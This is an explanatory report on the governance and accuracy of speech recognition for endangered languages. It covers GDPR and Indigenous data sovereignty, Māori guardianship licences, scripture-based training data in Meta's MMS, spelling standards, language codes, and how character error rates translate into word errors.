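Data protection law gives the elder rights that don't depend on who owns the tape. If the company is established in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even though she lives in New Zealand. A recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for using it, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that it argues outweighs hers. She can ask what it holds, object to the use and request deletion, although there are exceptions for research and archives.

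The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data, but a voice recording does not always count as biometric. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. Article 9 forbids processing such data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The stricter rule therefore covers a company that computes a voiceprint from an elder's interview to recognise her elsewhere, but not one that only transcribes the interview. The 2021 guidelines on voice assistants from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, call voice data inherently biometric but also link the stricter rule to identification.

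Speakers of minority languages may also qualify for the stricter protection because Article 9 covers data that reveal ethnic origin or religious beliefs. An elder talking in Māori about her ancestors reveals at least her ethnic origin. It is less clear whether speaking the language would be enough on its own, since many people speak a language without belonging to the people it comes from.

These rights have two large gaps for an endangered language. The GDPR does not protect the dead, although member states can choose to, and the speakers language workers value most have often died. The rights are also individual, so if the elder agrees to let the company use her voice, her neighbours have no say under data protection law.

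### A people's claim over its language

Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples comes closest to a collective right over the elder's story. It gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property over that heritage. Article 13 adds a right to revitalise, use and pass on their languages. Article 31 clearly covers a traditional story, but it is harder to say whether it covers a recogniser that has learned from the story which sounds go with which letters, since the drafters almost certainly did not have such systems in mind in 2007.

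The Declaration is not a treaty, and a tribe could not enforce it against a company. Te Kotahi Research Institute, a Māori research centre at the University of Waikato, writes in its *TKRI IP Guidelines* (2024) that the Declaration supports Indigenous rights "without creating direct mechanisms for enforceability". The institute also finds gaps in New Zealand's protection of Māori data and knowledge, and calls for reform of the country's intellectual property law.

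Indigenous data sovereignty is the broader claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, including recordings of their languages. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty* bases the Māori claim on te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Māori demographer Tahu Kukutai (2024) adds that New Zealand law already recognises the Māori language as a *taonga*, or treasure, that belongs to the Māori people.

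Many Māori would object to the word "own". In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the technologist Amber Craig treats information as a living treasure with its own life force and genealogy, which people look after for others. Māori call this guardianship *kaitiakitanga* and a guardian a *kaitiaki*. An owner may sell or destroy a recording, but a guardian has duties to the ancestors whose knowledge the recording holds and to their descendants. Hiding the recording can also breach those duties. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* warns that communities afraid of exploitation sometimes withhold knowledge even from their own people, which stops it from being passed on, and argues that nobody should keep data "as a relic in a museum".

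Communities have mostly claimed control over archives, datasets and software, rather than over a language itself. Te Hiku Media, for example, restricts the use of its recordings and tools, but anyone can still learn Māori. Control over a language itself would be alarming if it let a council forbid outsiders to speak the language, write a grammar of it or criticise the council in it. The objection that nobody can own a language is stronger when a company pays speakers to make new recordings. The tribe then has no recordings to withhold, and its case rests on the harm that a speech recogniser could do to people who never took part. That may be a good moral argument, but few courts would act on it.

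Many minorities can't make even this claim, because the Declaration covers only Indigenous peoples. Speakers of Upper Sorbian can appeal to the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages of 1992, which commits states to support such languages in schools, courts and broadcasting but gives speakers no control over recordings.

### Control of the trained model

A company that keeps its speech recogniser on its own servers controls it mostly by having the only copy. It is uncertain whether copyright protects the model's parameters, because a computer generated them, but the company hardly needs copyright if no one else can copy them.

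Owners of the training recordings can challenge this only if the model counts as a copy of them, and courts have disagreed about whether it does. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy of its training photographs, because it did not store them. A week later a court in Munich decided that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. A speech recogniser seems closer to the London case, since it transcribes new speech and does not normally reproduce its training recordings. If so, the station's copyright would cover copying the interview for training, but not the finished model.

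A community that trains its own model can decide when it is good enough to release. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes such a decision at Te Hiku Media. In the far north of New Zealand, native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like "hakarongo", but everyone spells it with *wh*. Te Hiku's recogniser had always handled this. A new version had a lower word error rate but began to write *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The station's language specialists refused to release it until the engineers had fixed the problem, which took about 90 more hours of recordings with regional accents and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that mixed languages. A company that looked only at the error rate would probably have released the new version.

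### The CARE principles and open data

The best-known statement of what data sovereignty requires is the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of researchers and activists, published in 2019. The four letters stand for:

- **Collective benefit:** people should design data systems so that Indigenous peoples benefit from the data.
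- **Authority to control:** others should recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in their data and support their power to govern it.
- **Responsibility:** anyone who works with the data should show openly how it supports Indigenous self-determination, and should help to build local skills.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later uses that may cause harm.

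The alliance wrote CARE as a companion to the 2016 FAIR principles, which scientists use to try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive can follow both. For example, it might list the language, date and format of the elder's interview in a public catalogue and let the tribe decide who may listen to the recording.

CARE is much harder to reconcile with open data, which anyone may use for any purpose. Authority to control means being able to refuse a particular user or an unforeseen use, and publishing data under an open licence gives up that power. Scientists have good reasons for wanting openness. They can't check a claimed error rate without the test recordings, and a graduate student in a poor country can use open data without personal connections.

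Critics reply that open data helps the people who already have the most. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, compares a researcher in Nairobi with a multinational company. Both can download the same African speech recordings on the same terms, but the company has the computers and engineers to build a product first and may take the market before anyone local has finished. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the most popular open licences, has heard similar complaints about African language datasets. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku Media argues that if Māori simply made their data open, they would further allow themselves "to be colonised digitally".

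Te Hiku has also benefited from openness. It built its first recogniser on an open-source model from Mozilla, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), and Mahelona encourages others to "embrace open software & hardware". It is not dishonest to use what Mozilla chose to give away while protecting recordings that elders gave in trust. The elders' grandchildren may also care how the recordings are used. But if every small-language community withheld its recordings, each would start with a worse model, trained on fewer languages.

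Communities often don't get to make this choice, because whoever pays for a dataset decides how to license it. Chijioke Okorie, a legal scholar whom Tarkowski quotes, says that funders of African datasets typically require creators to waive all their rights. Okorie would like funders to be less prescriptive. In workshops, Okorie also found that many language researchers used open licences "without fully understanding them". Those researchers are unlikely to have explained the terms properly to the speakers.

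### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence to put guardianship into a form that outsiders would recognise. The licence has several versions for different tools and data. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers an online service that processes Māori speech or text sent by other software. Its main terms are as follows.

- **Who may use it.** Te Hiku may grant access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Nobody has a right to it.
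- **Who decides.** Guardianship of the service "remains with" the station, so using it, even for years, never turns into ownership.
- **What users may not do.** The licence bans surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori corpora (collections of text or speech), among other uses, as Kukutai reports. The last ban stops a company from using the service to transcribe thousands of Māori videos and training its own recogniser on the results.
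- **Who looks after what users send in.** Whoever was guardian of a recording before stays its guardian. If another tribe's radio station uploads an interview, that station decides by its own customs whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.
- **How the terms change.** The licence is "a living license", and Te Hiku can revise it.

The version for Rongo, a pronunciation app, treats users' recordings differently, making Te Hiku Media the guardian of whatever people share. This is closer to the promise it made to the roughly 2,500 people who recorded sentences for its first dataset. One of them told MIT Technology Review that the station had said it would look after the recordings, "but you still own your audio".

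*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* also states that, under the licence, any benefit from the data goes back to the people it came from, and that the station reinvests it in the language.

The licence is vague by commercial standards. A software firm can't tell in advance whether its plans fit Māori values, and it would be risky to build a product on terms that the other side can rewrite. In the version for Kaituhi, the station's transcription tool, Te Hiku Media states outright that the licence will evolve "as we see fit". The vagueness is partly deliberate, because it lets the station refuse harmful uses that nobody had imagined when it wrote the terms. It also means that would-be users have to talk to the station, whereas open licences appeal to people mostly because they don't require such a conversation.

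| Licence | Who may use the material | Conditions | Who decides about a new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Anyone | None | The user |
| CC BY 4.0 | Anyone | Credit the source and mark changes | The user |
| Apache 2.0 | Anyone | Keep the licence and notices, and mark changes | The user |
| Kaitiakitanga (API version) | People whom Te Hiku accepts | No surveillance, tracking or building of Māori corpora, among other bans | Te Hiku Media |
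| NOODL | Anyone, on terms that depend on the country | Credit, the same licence for adaptations, and a benefit from users in rich countries | The user, after providing any benefit the dataset's provider has set |

Common Voice volunteers give their recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons licence. Meta released the Omnilingual ASR models under Apache 2.0, a software licence that also covers patents, and its paid speakers' recordings under CC BY, another Creative Commons licence. Neither of the licences Meta chose bans surveillance, and Meta can't withdraw either.

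Having to ask permission can slow useful research. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, a 2023 notice, says that its small team can't answer every request and will put Indigenous communities first. A linguist in Germany with a harmless question about vowels may never get a reply. Te Hiku is right to serve a tribe reviving its language before the linguist. But leaving requests unanswered helps nobody, and a guardian could avoid some of these cases by publishing a list of uses, such as teaching in schools, that need no separate permission. At least one government body has adopted the approach. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a New Zealand government lab's policy, makes the Kaitiakitanga licence the default for cultural content, and the lab has Te Hiku's permission to use it.

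### African licences with different terms for rich countries

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) is a compromise between open data and case-by-case permission. Okorie and Melissa Omino, another legal scholar, designed it with colleagues for African language datasets. Tarkowski's report is the fullest outside assessment, though the Mozilla Foundation both supported the licence's development and commissioned the report.

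NOODL starts from an ordinary open licence, under which everyone must credit the source and share adaptations under the same terms. Users in developing countries, which the licence defines as any country the World Bank does not class as high-income, have no further duties. Users elsewhere must first provide a benefit specified by the dataset's provider, such as money, computing time, training or a share in the development work. Both groups may use the data commercially.

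The first dataset licensed under NOODL, and still the only one as of April 2026, contains speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University led the work, and the people who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops.

A country's income is a crude measure of a user's power. When Tarkowski wrote, China was not a high-income country, so its largest technology companies did not have to provide a benefit, while a Māori radio station would have to because New Zealand is a high-income country. China is also close to the World Bank's high-income threshold, so a small rise in its average income could change its companies' obligations even if the companies stayed the same.

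Lelapa AI, an African research lab, argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world instead, and its Esethu licence does so. Lelapa modelled the licence on NOODL and first used it for recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language. Under Esethu, the Chinese companies lose their exemption, but so does a university in Bangladesh or Bolivia. Basing the terms on the user's revenue or computing power would be fairer, but these are harder to check than an address.

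### Enforcement once the audio is online

Conditions on the use of data are hard to enforce when nobody can detect violations. A finished model does not show which recordings it was trained on, and a community may learn little by asking the developer. OpenAI, for example, did not answer questions about the Māori audio in Whisper. Tarkowski considers enforcement one of the main doubts about NOODL, because someone would have to monitor benefit sharing for as long as anyone uses the data.

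A licence binds only those who accept it, so it does not bind a company that finds the elder's interview on someone else's website. The station would have to sue the company for copyright infringement and overcome any defence based on the exceptions for data mining. In the EU, no contract can override the research exception, so a university with lawful access to a recording may mine it for research whatever the licence says.

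But the exception depends on lawful access, which a guardian can refuse. Keeping recordings off the open web works much better than publishing them with strict terms. Similarly, Te Hiku can cut off a user who abuses its online model service, which Meta can't do with Omnilingual ASR. When material must circulate, the New Zealand government lab writes the licence into the image, report or video itself, so that every copy includes the terms.

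Licences can also prevent misuse without a lawsuit. Lawyers at large companies prefer data without legal problems, so these companies would probably respect a licence that clearly bans surveillance. A secret police force would not, so a community that fears its own government can't rely on a licence and may be safer if it never gives the recordings to outsiders.

### A synthetic voice and its guardians

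Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has tried to keep a model under its community's control from the start. He and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built a synthetic voice that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), Google funded the work with an unrestricted gift.

The voice is that of Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language teacher who agreed to the project and was paid for it. She read from books and then from a long list of sentences and rare words, which gave 7 hours and 45 minutes of usable recordings. Eng trained three open-source systems on them and chose Piper, which can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection. When 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, tried to tell the synthetic voice from the real one, they were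 right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

By May 2026 the voice was ready, but Keegan had not released it. He was discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. He accepts that the voice is Katipa's under ordinary intellectual property law. In Māori terms, he says, it came down to her from her ancestors and she looks after it for her grandchildren, so the tribes should be its guardians, not the university.

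Katipa's legal claim may be weaker than Keegan suggests. Copyright does not protect a voice itself, and the university arranged the recordings, so without a contract the university might have the better claim to them. That would make the planned transfer more generous, and more necessary if the tribes are to have any formal control.

The case for withholding this model is stronger than the case for withholding a recogniser, which only writes down what people say. If Keegan published the model, any stranger could make it say anything in a synthetic voice that sounds enough like Katipa to fool some of her family. But withholding it means that a blind speaker of the dialect has to wait for the tribes before using it in a screen reader.

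Three guardians may also disagree. One tribe might want the voice used in every school, while another wants to keep it for ceremonies and its own members. A sensible arrangement would let them start with the uses that all three accept and leave the rest for later. This favours the most cautious tribe, but the tribes could limit that by setting a date to reconsider each refusal and by including people who need the technology in the discussion.

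Guardianship also has running costs. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated a year of web hosting and computing power for the voice. Because Piper runs offline, the tribes could keep using the model without Catalyst, but someone would still have to maintain it.

### Data commons

A data commons is a more general form of the same idea, in which the members of a community decide together how others may use their data, and the benefits return to them. The GovLab, a research group on data governance, is working with Microsoft and UNESCO to set up a training programme for Indigenous language and culture projects of this kind. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes six months of workshops and mentoring, after which teams present their proposals to possible funders.

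A commons could suit communities that want neither to publish everything nor to lock it away. But the programme's organisers can't simply give every community the same rules. *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, summarises a GovLab webinar where Indigenous experts warned that a single governance model becomes a way to pressure communities from above. The experts also wanted large institutions to "walk the talk" on Indigenous control.

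For a company such as Microsoft, which sells speech recognition, that would mean helping a community build an archive and accepting that the company may never get to train models on it.

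## How scripture, standard spelling and language codes shape the recogniser

For hundreds of languages, the main source of speech with matching text is a recorded reading of the New Testament. Missionary organisations translated and recorded the book to win converts, and developers of speech recognisers later found this material convenient for training. Hutchinson (2024) explains in *Modeling the Sacred* that the Bible attracts researchers because it exists in more than 2,000 languages, often in electronic form, and its numbered verses line up across translations.

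For MMS, Meta's 2023 recogniser, Pratap and colleagues found New Testament recordings in 1,362 languages and matching text for 1,130 of them. After cleaning, 1,107 languages remained, and these are the ones MMS transcribes. They also used untranscribed Bible stories, sermons and songs to train software to identify thousands more languages. According to *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026), religious recordings are still among the only speech data for many small languages. For Meta's later Omnilingual ASR, Keren and colleagues added many other recordings but gave low priority to languages that MMS already covered, so the New Testament probably still makes up most of the transcribed speech for many of those languages.

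Missionary priorities therefore affect which languages get a recogniser. Hutchinson cites linguists who observed that SIL International, a large Bible translation organisation, is least likely to work on the most endangered languages. As a result, these languages may have the least translated scripture.

### Matching the audio to the text

A recorded chapter lasts 6.7 minutes on average and can run to 43, which is too long to train on. Pratap and colleagues cut the chapters into verses of about 12 seconds. They had no speakers of most of the languages to mark where each verse began, so they used forced alignment, in which software is given the text and only has to work out when the reader says each part of it.

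They first converted every script into plain Latin letters, so that one model could handle all the languages. That model, trained on existing recordings in 127 languages, estimated the probability of each letter in each short slice of sound. An algorithm then found the most probable way to match the chapter's letters, in order, to the slices. A wildcard symbol accounted for the chapter announcements that readers often made before starting, and for digits in the text, which the model could not match to sounds.

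To find bad matches, the team gave each verse a score:

score = (1/*T*) × [log P(known text) − log P(free guess)]

Here *T* is the number of slices, and the free guess is what the model would write without seeing the text. The free guess is always at least as probable as the known text, so the score is never above zero. Verses passed if they scored above −0.2, meaning the known text was on average at least 82% as probable per slice as the free guess. The team trained a better alignment model on these verses and used it to realign everything.

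Some readers had paraphrased or added their own interpretation. As a last check, the team trained a recogniser on half of each recording and used it to transcribe the other half. They threw out any verse with a character error rate above 10%, which removed about 1.7% of the material.

### One reader and one book

The resulting collection is large but unusual. Most languages have a single reader, often a man, and for 38% of languages the only version is a dramatised one with background music. Nobody interrupts or forgets what they were saying, and the vocabulary includes many mentions of fishermen but none of phones.

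Pratap and colleagues trained recognisers on ten hours of scripture or ten hours of Common Voice, which has many speakers and more varied text, and tested them on other read sentences in 18 languages. The average character error rate was 12.2% with scripture and 9.3% with Common Voice. The scripture recordings have fewer women's voices than men's, but the recogniser trained on them was not consistently worse on women's speech. In a test on 27 languages, it made more errors on men in 14 and more on women in 13. Relying on one voice can do far more harm when the speech being recognised isn't read aloud. In *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025), a Cornish recogniser trained on one speaker had a word error rate of 7.7% on similar readings and 72.6% on an interview.

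More varied recordings take a lot of work. For *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a collection of Kenyan speech, contributors read sentences on eleven subjects. Native speakers had first translated some of these sentences into Maasai and Somali. Each hour of usable speech required 800 to 1,000 sentences, so replacing the 40 hours that MMS has for an average language would take at least 32,000 sentences.

### Whether religion gets into the transcripts

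A recogniser trained on scripture might write biblical words that nobody said. Pratap and colleagues tested for this by comparing how often each word occurred in their New Testament data and in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. They listed a word as possibly biased if its share of the New Testament data was at least twice its share of the web text.

Two sets of recognisers then transcribed the same recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences in 51 languages. One set was trained on the New Testament and the other on similar Wikipedia readings. The listed words made up a larger share of the output from the New Testament set, but only by 0.7 percentage points on average.

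The lists were crude and included many ordinary words. The English one contained *you*, *that* and *they*, and a Mongolian speaker found that most of the suspect Mongolian words were ordinary. Only two of the Persian words were religious, those for "Jesus" and "spirit". The scripture-trained recogniser wrote them four times, and the other recogniser never did. The 0.7 points may therefore overstate the religious bias, but the common words could also mask a sharp rise in a few rare religious ones.

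The test is fairly good evidence that these recognisers do not insert many religious words when they transcribe ordinary speech. The evidence is weaker for the smallest languages, because the 51 languages tested all had web text and a set of test recordings, which most languages in MMS lack.

Translation software is at greater risk than a speech recogniser of reproducing scripture from its training data, because it has more freedom in choosing words. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes a translator into English from Guarani Mbya, which has about 6,000 speakers in Brazil. Adding the New Testament to training data of some 3,000 sentence pairs from stories, schoolbooks and a dictionary made the translator more accurate, even on sentences unrelated to the Bible. But 14 of 300 test translations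 (4.7%) showed possible traces of scripture. In one, "he killed three tapirs" became "he killed three of the jesus". Most of the 14, including one counted because it mentioned a bagel, were less clear.

A recogniser's output has to match the audio, which limits such mistakes. The Transformer version of Omnilingual ASR also bases each character on the ones it has already produced, so it could favour familiar phrases more than the simpler models in the MMS test. This is worth testing in languages where most of its training text is scripture.

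### Whether to use scripture at all

The translations' origin in missionary work raises a separate objection, which would remain even if the recogniser never wrote "Jesus" by mistake. Pratap and colleagues consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. Pratap and colleagues add that this does not hold for every religion's texts, and mention the traditional objection to translating the Quran. The consultation is reasonable evidence that the project would not offend most Christians, but it leaves out Indigenous people whose religion the missionaries were trying to replace.

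Hutchinson is mainly concerned with the Indigenous peoples into whose languages scripture was translated. These translations were often tools of conversion, and missions sometimes made schooling and medical care depend on converting. The Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua, whom Hutchinson cites, describes the meeting of missionary religions with Indigenous cultures as cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks this is right in some cases but perhaps too strong in others, where communities adapted Christianity to their own ways. A developer who buys recordings from a missionary organisation today may also be paying for more missions.

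However, Hutchinson also notes that some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive, and that recordings of the Bible in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, still follow the community's customs about speakers who have died. A developer therefore can't tell from a translation's colonial origin whether its readers would object today. Hutchinson does not weigh the benefits against the harms or call for a ban, but does show that Christian ethicists were not the only people to consult. The practical advice is to ask the communities concerned.

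Pinhanez and colleagues take a stricter view, treating Bible translations as potentially "toxic" data that is acceptable in contained laboratory experiments but not in systems people use, unless the Indigenous community explicitly agrees. The 14 contaminated translations support this rule for machine translators, but the case for applying it to recognisers rests more on the history. The rule is a sensible default because a community that nobody has asked has not agreed. But some speakers are devout Christians who may be glad to see their Bible used, and an outside researcher shouldn't refuse on their behalf either.

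Developers can build translation systems without the Bible, but the results are uneven. Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2025), in *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*, excluded religious texts and obtained consent from the writers whose works they used. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, their translator into Portuguese scored 66.9 for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language, but only 40.2 for Guarani Mbya.

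The missionary past is harder to avoid than scripture, since the Guarani Mbya dictionary that Gonçalves and colleagues used comes from SIL's own archive. Leaving out scripture is also a greater loss in speech recognition, because a dictionary contains no recordings. For many of the languages in MMS, the choice at present is probably between a recogniser trained on scripture and none.

Copyright also restricts the use of religious texts. Masakhane, an African network of language researchers, trained translation models on Jehovah's Witnesses' texts until lawyers advised in 2023 that this infringed copyright. Masakhane then asked for permission, and the Witnesses refused. *OpenBibleTTS* (Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only scripture under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse. It provides 3,469 hours of verse-length recordings in 37 languages for training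 synthetic voices, and these could also be used to train recognisers.

The publisher's agreement to the licence is enough to make the release lawful, but it doesn't show that the readers expected their recordings to become training data or that their communities approved. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that religious texts can be sensitive and avoid implying that any faith community endorses their work. Their 37 languages include large ones such as Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese, so openly licensed scripture helps small languages much less than the larger collection behind MMS does.

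### Which spelling the recogniser writes

A recogniser learns to spell from the transcripts it is trained on. If the transcripts come from a New Testament, it will use the translators' spelling, even if local schools have since adopted a different one. Pinhanez and colleagues borrow the phrase "orthographies of domination" for the writing systems associated with such translations. Standards unconnected to missionaries can also put pressure on speakers.

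Kichwa, an Indigenous language of Ecuador with at least 300,000 speakers, changed its official spelling in 1998. The word for "child", spelled *huahua* under the 1980 standard, became *wawa*, though some people still use the older system informally. Taguchi, Saransig and colleagues (2024), in *KILLKAN*, trained a recogniser on about four hours of a Kichwa radio drama, which they transcribed in the 1998 spelling. They warn that the recogniser might become "an implicit force" towards standardised Kichwa, which they think could help literacy but reduce the diversity of the language.

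During training, the program counts any departure from the transcript as an error, even one that a Kichwa reader would accept. About 12% of the recogniser's errors in one set of recordings were acceptable alternatives, such as *kikinpa* for *kikinpak*. Developers who want a lower error rate will therefore try to eliminate these alternatives.

People who dictate messages then have to accept the standard form or correct it every time, and most will probably accept it. If developers later train on those messages, regional forms will become rarer still. This prediction is plausible, but Taguchi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's Kichwa had changed.

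Speakers can share a spelling and keep their own accents. Kichwa speakers in Imbabura and Chimborazo pronounce the middle of *alli* ("good") differently but can write it the same way, just as Māori speakers in the far north write *wh* and say *h*. Standardising the text loses more information when dialects have different words or endings. If the recogniser replaces a regional ending with the standard one, the transcript no longer records what the speaker said and would mislead a linguist studying the dialect.

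The case for a standard spelling is still strong. It lets schools share textbooks, and a search for *wawa* will find every recording that mentions a child. Pooling dialects also helps when a recogniser has only four hours of speech to learn from. Pinhanez and colleagues ran writing workshops for Guarani Mbya students who spoke the language fluently but were still learning to write it and hardly seemed to write it online. They argue that people forget a language more easily if they can't read and write it. Such students need help with spelling, which is hard to give without an agreed standard.

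A good compromise would be to make the standard the default and let users choose regional forms. Developers could also stop counting accepted variants as errors. Someone who knows the dialects would have to list the variants, but that is much less work than building a recogniser for each dialect.

### What counts as a language

Before training, developers must decide which recordings belong to the same language. Keren and colleagues say there is no strict scientific definition of a language, so they started from ISO 639-3, an international standard that gives each language a three-letter code. If a variety has no code of its own, developers can easily label it as a larger neighbouring language. The recogniser may then transcribe its speakers using the neighbour's words and spelling, while the developer counts them as covered.

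Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, has one ISO code but several written varieties. Meta followed Common Voice's volunteers in labelling two of them, Vallader and Sutsilvan, separately. The label for Sutsilvan, "roh_Latn_suts1235", combines the code for Romansh, the code for the Latin script and an identifier from Glottolog, a more detailed catalogue of languages. Glottolog's classification of Ladin, spoken in the Italian Alps, was disputed among speakers working with Meta. Meta therefore used labels that the community supported, "gherd" and "valbadia", from a registry of internet language tags.

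These decisions affect the language totals that companies advertise. The ISO code for Malay as a group covers 36 other codes, including Indonesian, so a developer could count one language or dozens. Keren and colleagues avoided such broad codes where they could. Pratap and colleagues trained MMS to treat western and eastern Poqomchi', two dialects of a Mayan language, as separate languages, but merged them for the software that identifies languages. Separate labels preserve differences between varieties but leave less speech to learn from under each label.

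Even a good system of codes fails if people attach the wrong code to a language. The speakers who checked Meta's paid recordings found wrong codes in 20 of 206 languages. Such errors often happen because a language has several names and a collector who can't find the familiar one invents a new code. People also confuse spoken languages with signed ones that have similar names, such as Hausa and Hausa Sign Language. Arabic and Fula (a group of West African varieties) were especially difficult.

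The check covered at most five audio files and ten transcripts per language, and Keren and colleagues warn against generalising from it to whole datasets. But these were new recordings from paid collectors seeking particular languages, so the labels that software assigns to web audio may well be worse. A Fula speaker could choose the right name from a menu and still get a transcript in another variety. The speaker would notice at once, but an engineer who doesn't know Fula would think the system covers the language.

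## What coverage figures say about accuracy

Nobody can read a recogniser's output in 1,600 languages to judge it, so developers summarise its accuracy in a few averages. Meta's main figure for Omnilingual ASR is a character error rate (CER) of 10% or lower in 78% of languages. Keren and colleagues obtained it with the largest model, which met this threshold in 1,237 of 1,570 languages, leaving out languages that did not fit any of their 14 groupings. A second count, which groups languages by how much training speech they have, includes about a hundred more, and 1,272 of its 1,676 languages (76%) met the threshold.

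The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but what the figures mean for a speaker depends on how many words contain errors at a 10% character error rate (CER) and on what kind of speech Meta tested.

### From characters to words

Suppose that each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever happens to its neighbours. A five-letter word is correct only if all five letters are, and the probability of that is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. About four words in ten would then contain an error. For words of *L* letters the formula is:

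share of words with an error = 1 − (1 − CER)^*L*

With eight-letter words, the share rises to 57%.

Real errors tend to cluster. A cough or an unfamiliar name may garble one word and leave the words on either side correct. A CER of 10% averages half an error per five-letter word, so if each damaged word contains two errors, only a quarter of the words are damaged. The word error rate (WER) is therefore usually lower than the formula gives. It can be higher when a recogniser misplaces spaces, because one missing space counts as one character error but makes two words wrong.

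Four tests that measured both rates show this happening in each direction. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested Omnilingual ASR on 39 African languages. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Bambara, a major language of Mali. Gatere built and tested a recogniser for Dholuo, a Kenyan language, and Taguchi and colleagues did the same for Ikema, an endangered language of southern Japan.

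| Test | CER | WER predicted for five-letter words | WER measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 African languages, medians (Muchai and colleagues) | 9% | 38% | 34% |
| Dholuo (Gatere) | 9.6% | 40% | 34% |
| Ikema (Taguchi and colleagues) | 14.8% | 55% | 65% |
| Bambara (Diallo and colleagues) | 15.1% | 56% | 63% |

Bambara builds long compounds such as *kiiritigɛfanga* ("judicial power"), which recognisers often split in two. In one seven-word sentence, the character error rate (CER) was only 5.9% but the word error rate (WER) was 85.7%, and a Bambara reader would hardly have noticed most of the errors. Ikema has no official spelling, and people disagree about where its words end. Two trained transcribers of the same recording differed on 17% of characters and 46% of words, so a recogniser that matched one of them perfectly would have had a WER of about 46% against the other.

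Word error rate also treats all errors alike, however serious, and captures tone poorly. In many African languages, a change of pitch can turn one word into another, so *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) adds a separate tone error rate.

### Where Omnilingual ASR meets the threshold

Most of the languages that meet Meta's threshold of a CER below 10% have at least 10 hours of transcribed speech. The threshold was met by 236 of the 249 languages with more than 50 hours, 841 of the 881 with between 10 and 50 hours, and only 195 of the 546 (36%) with less than 10 hours. The average CER in this last group was 18.0%, which by the formula would mean an error in 63% of five-letter words. Many of the languages that Meta added with its paid recordings probably belong to this group.

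For languages absent from training, the zero-shot version's best average CER was 14.4% with ten example recordings, which would mean errors in about 54% of five-letter words. With five recordings, the average was 17.6%. In a separate experiment on 32 other withheld languages, Keren and colleagues found that five random examples gave a CER of 17.9% on scripture readings, while examples close in meaning to the recording gave 15.9%. A community that wants to transcribe radio interviews would therefore do well to supply examples on similar subjects.

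The middle group's 95% success rate needs qualifying because many of its languages use the same New Testament reading for both training and testing, so the recogniser has often been trained on many hours of the test voice. The next table shows how much results vary between test sets. The first results column is for the largest encoder with the simpler CTC decoder, and the second is from a separate experiment with a Transformer decoder and a language code.

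| Test set | Kind of speech | CER, CTC | CER, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | Audiobooks in eight languages | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| MMS-lab | Mostly New Testament readings | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| FLEURS | Read Wikipedia sentences | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Common Voice | Sentences read by volunteers | 15.8% | 7.9% |
| Omnilingual ASR Corpus | Spontaneous answers to questions | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| Babel | Telephone conversations | not given | 19.3% |

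Character errors were about five to seven times as common in the spontaneous corpus as in scripture. Part of this gap arises because the two sets cover different languages, and those in the spontaneous set mostly have less training speech. Keren and colleagues warn against comparing results across test sets, but that warning also applies to the 78% figure, which combines languages tested on scripture with languages tested on conversation.

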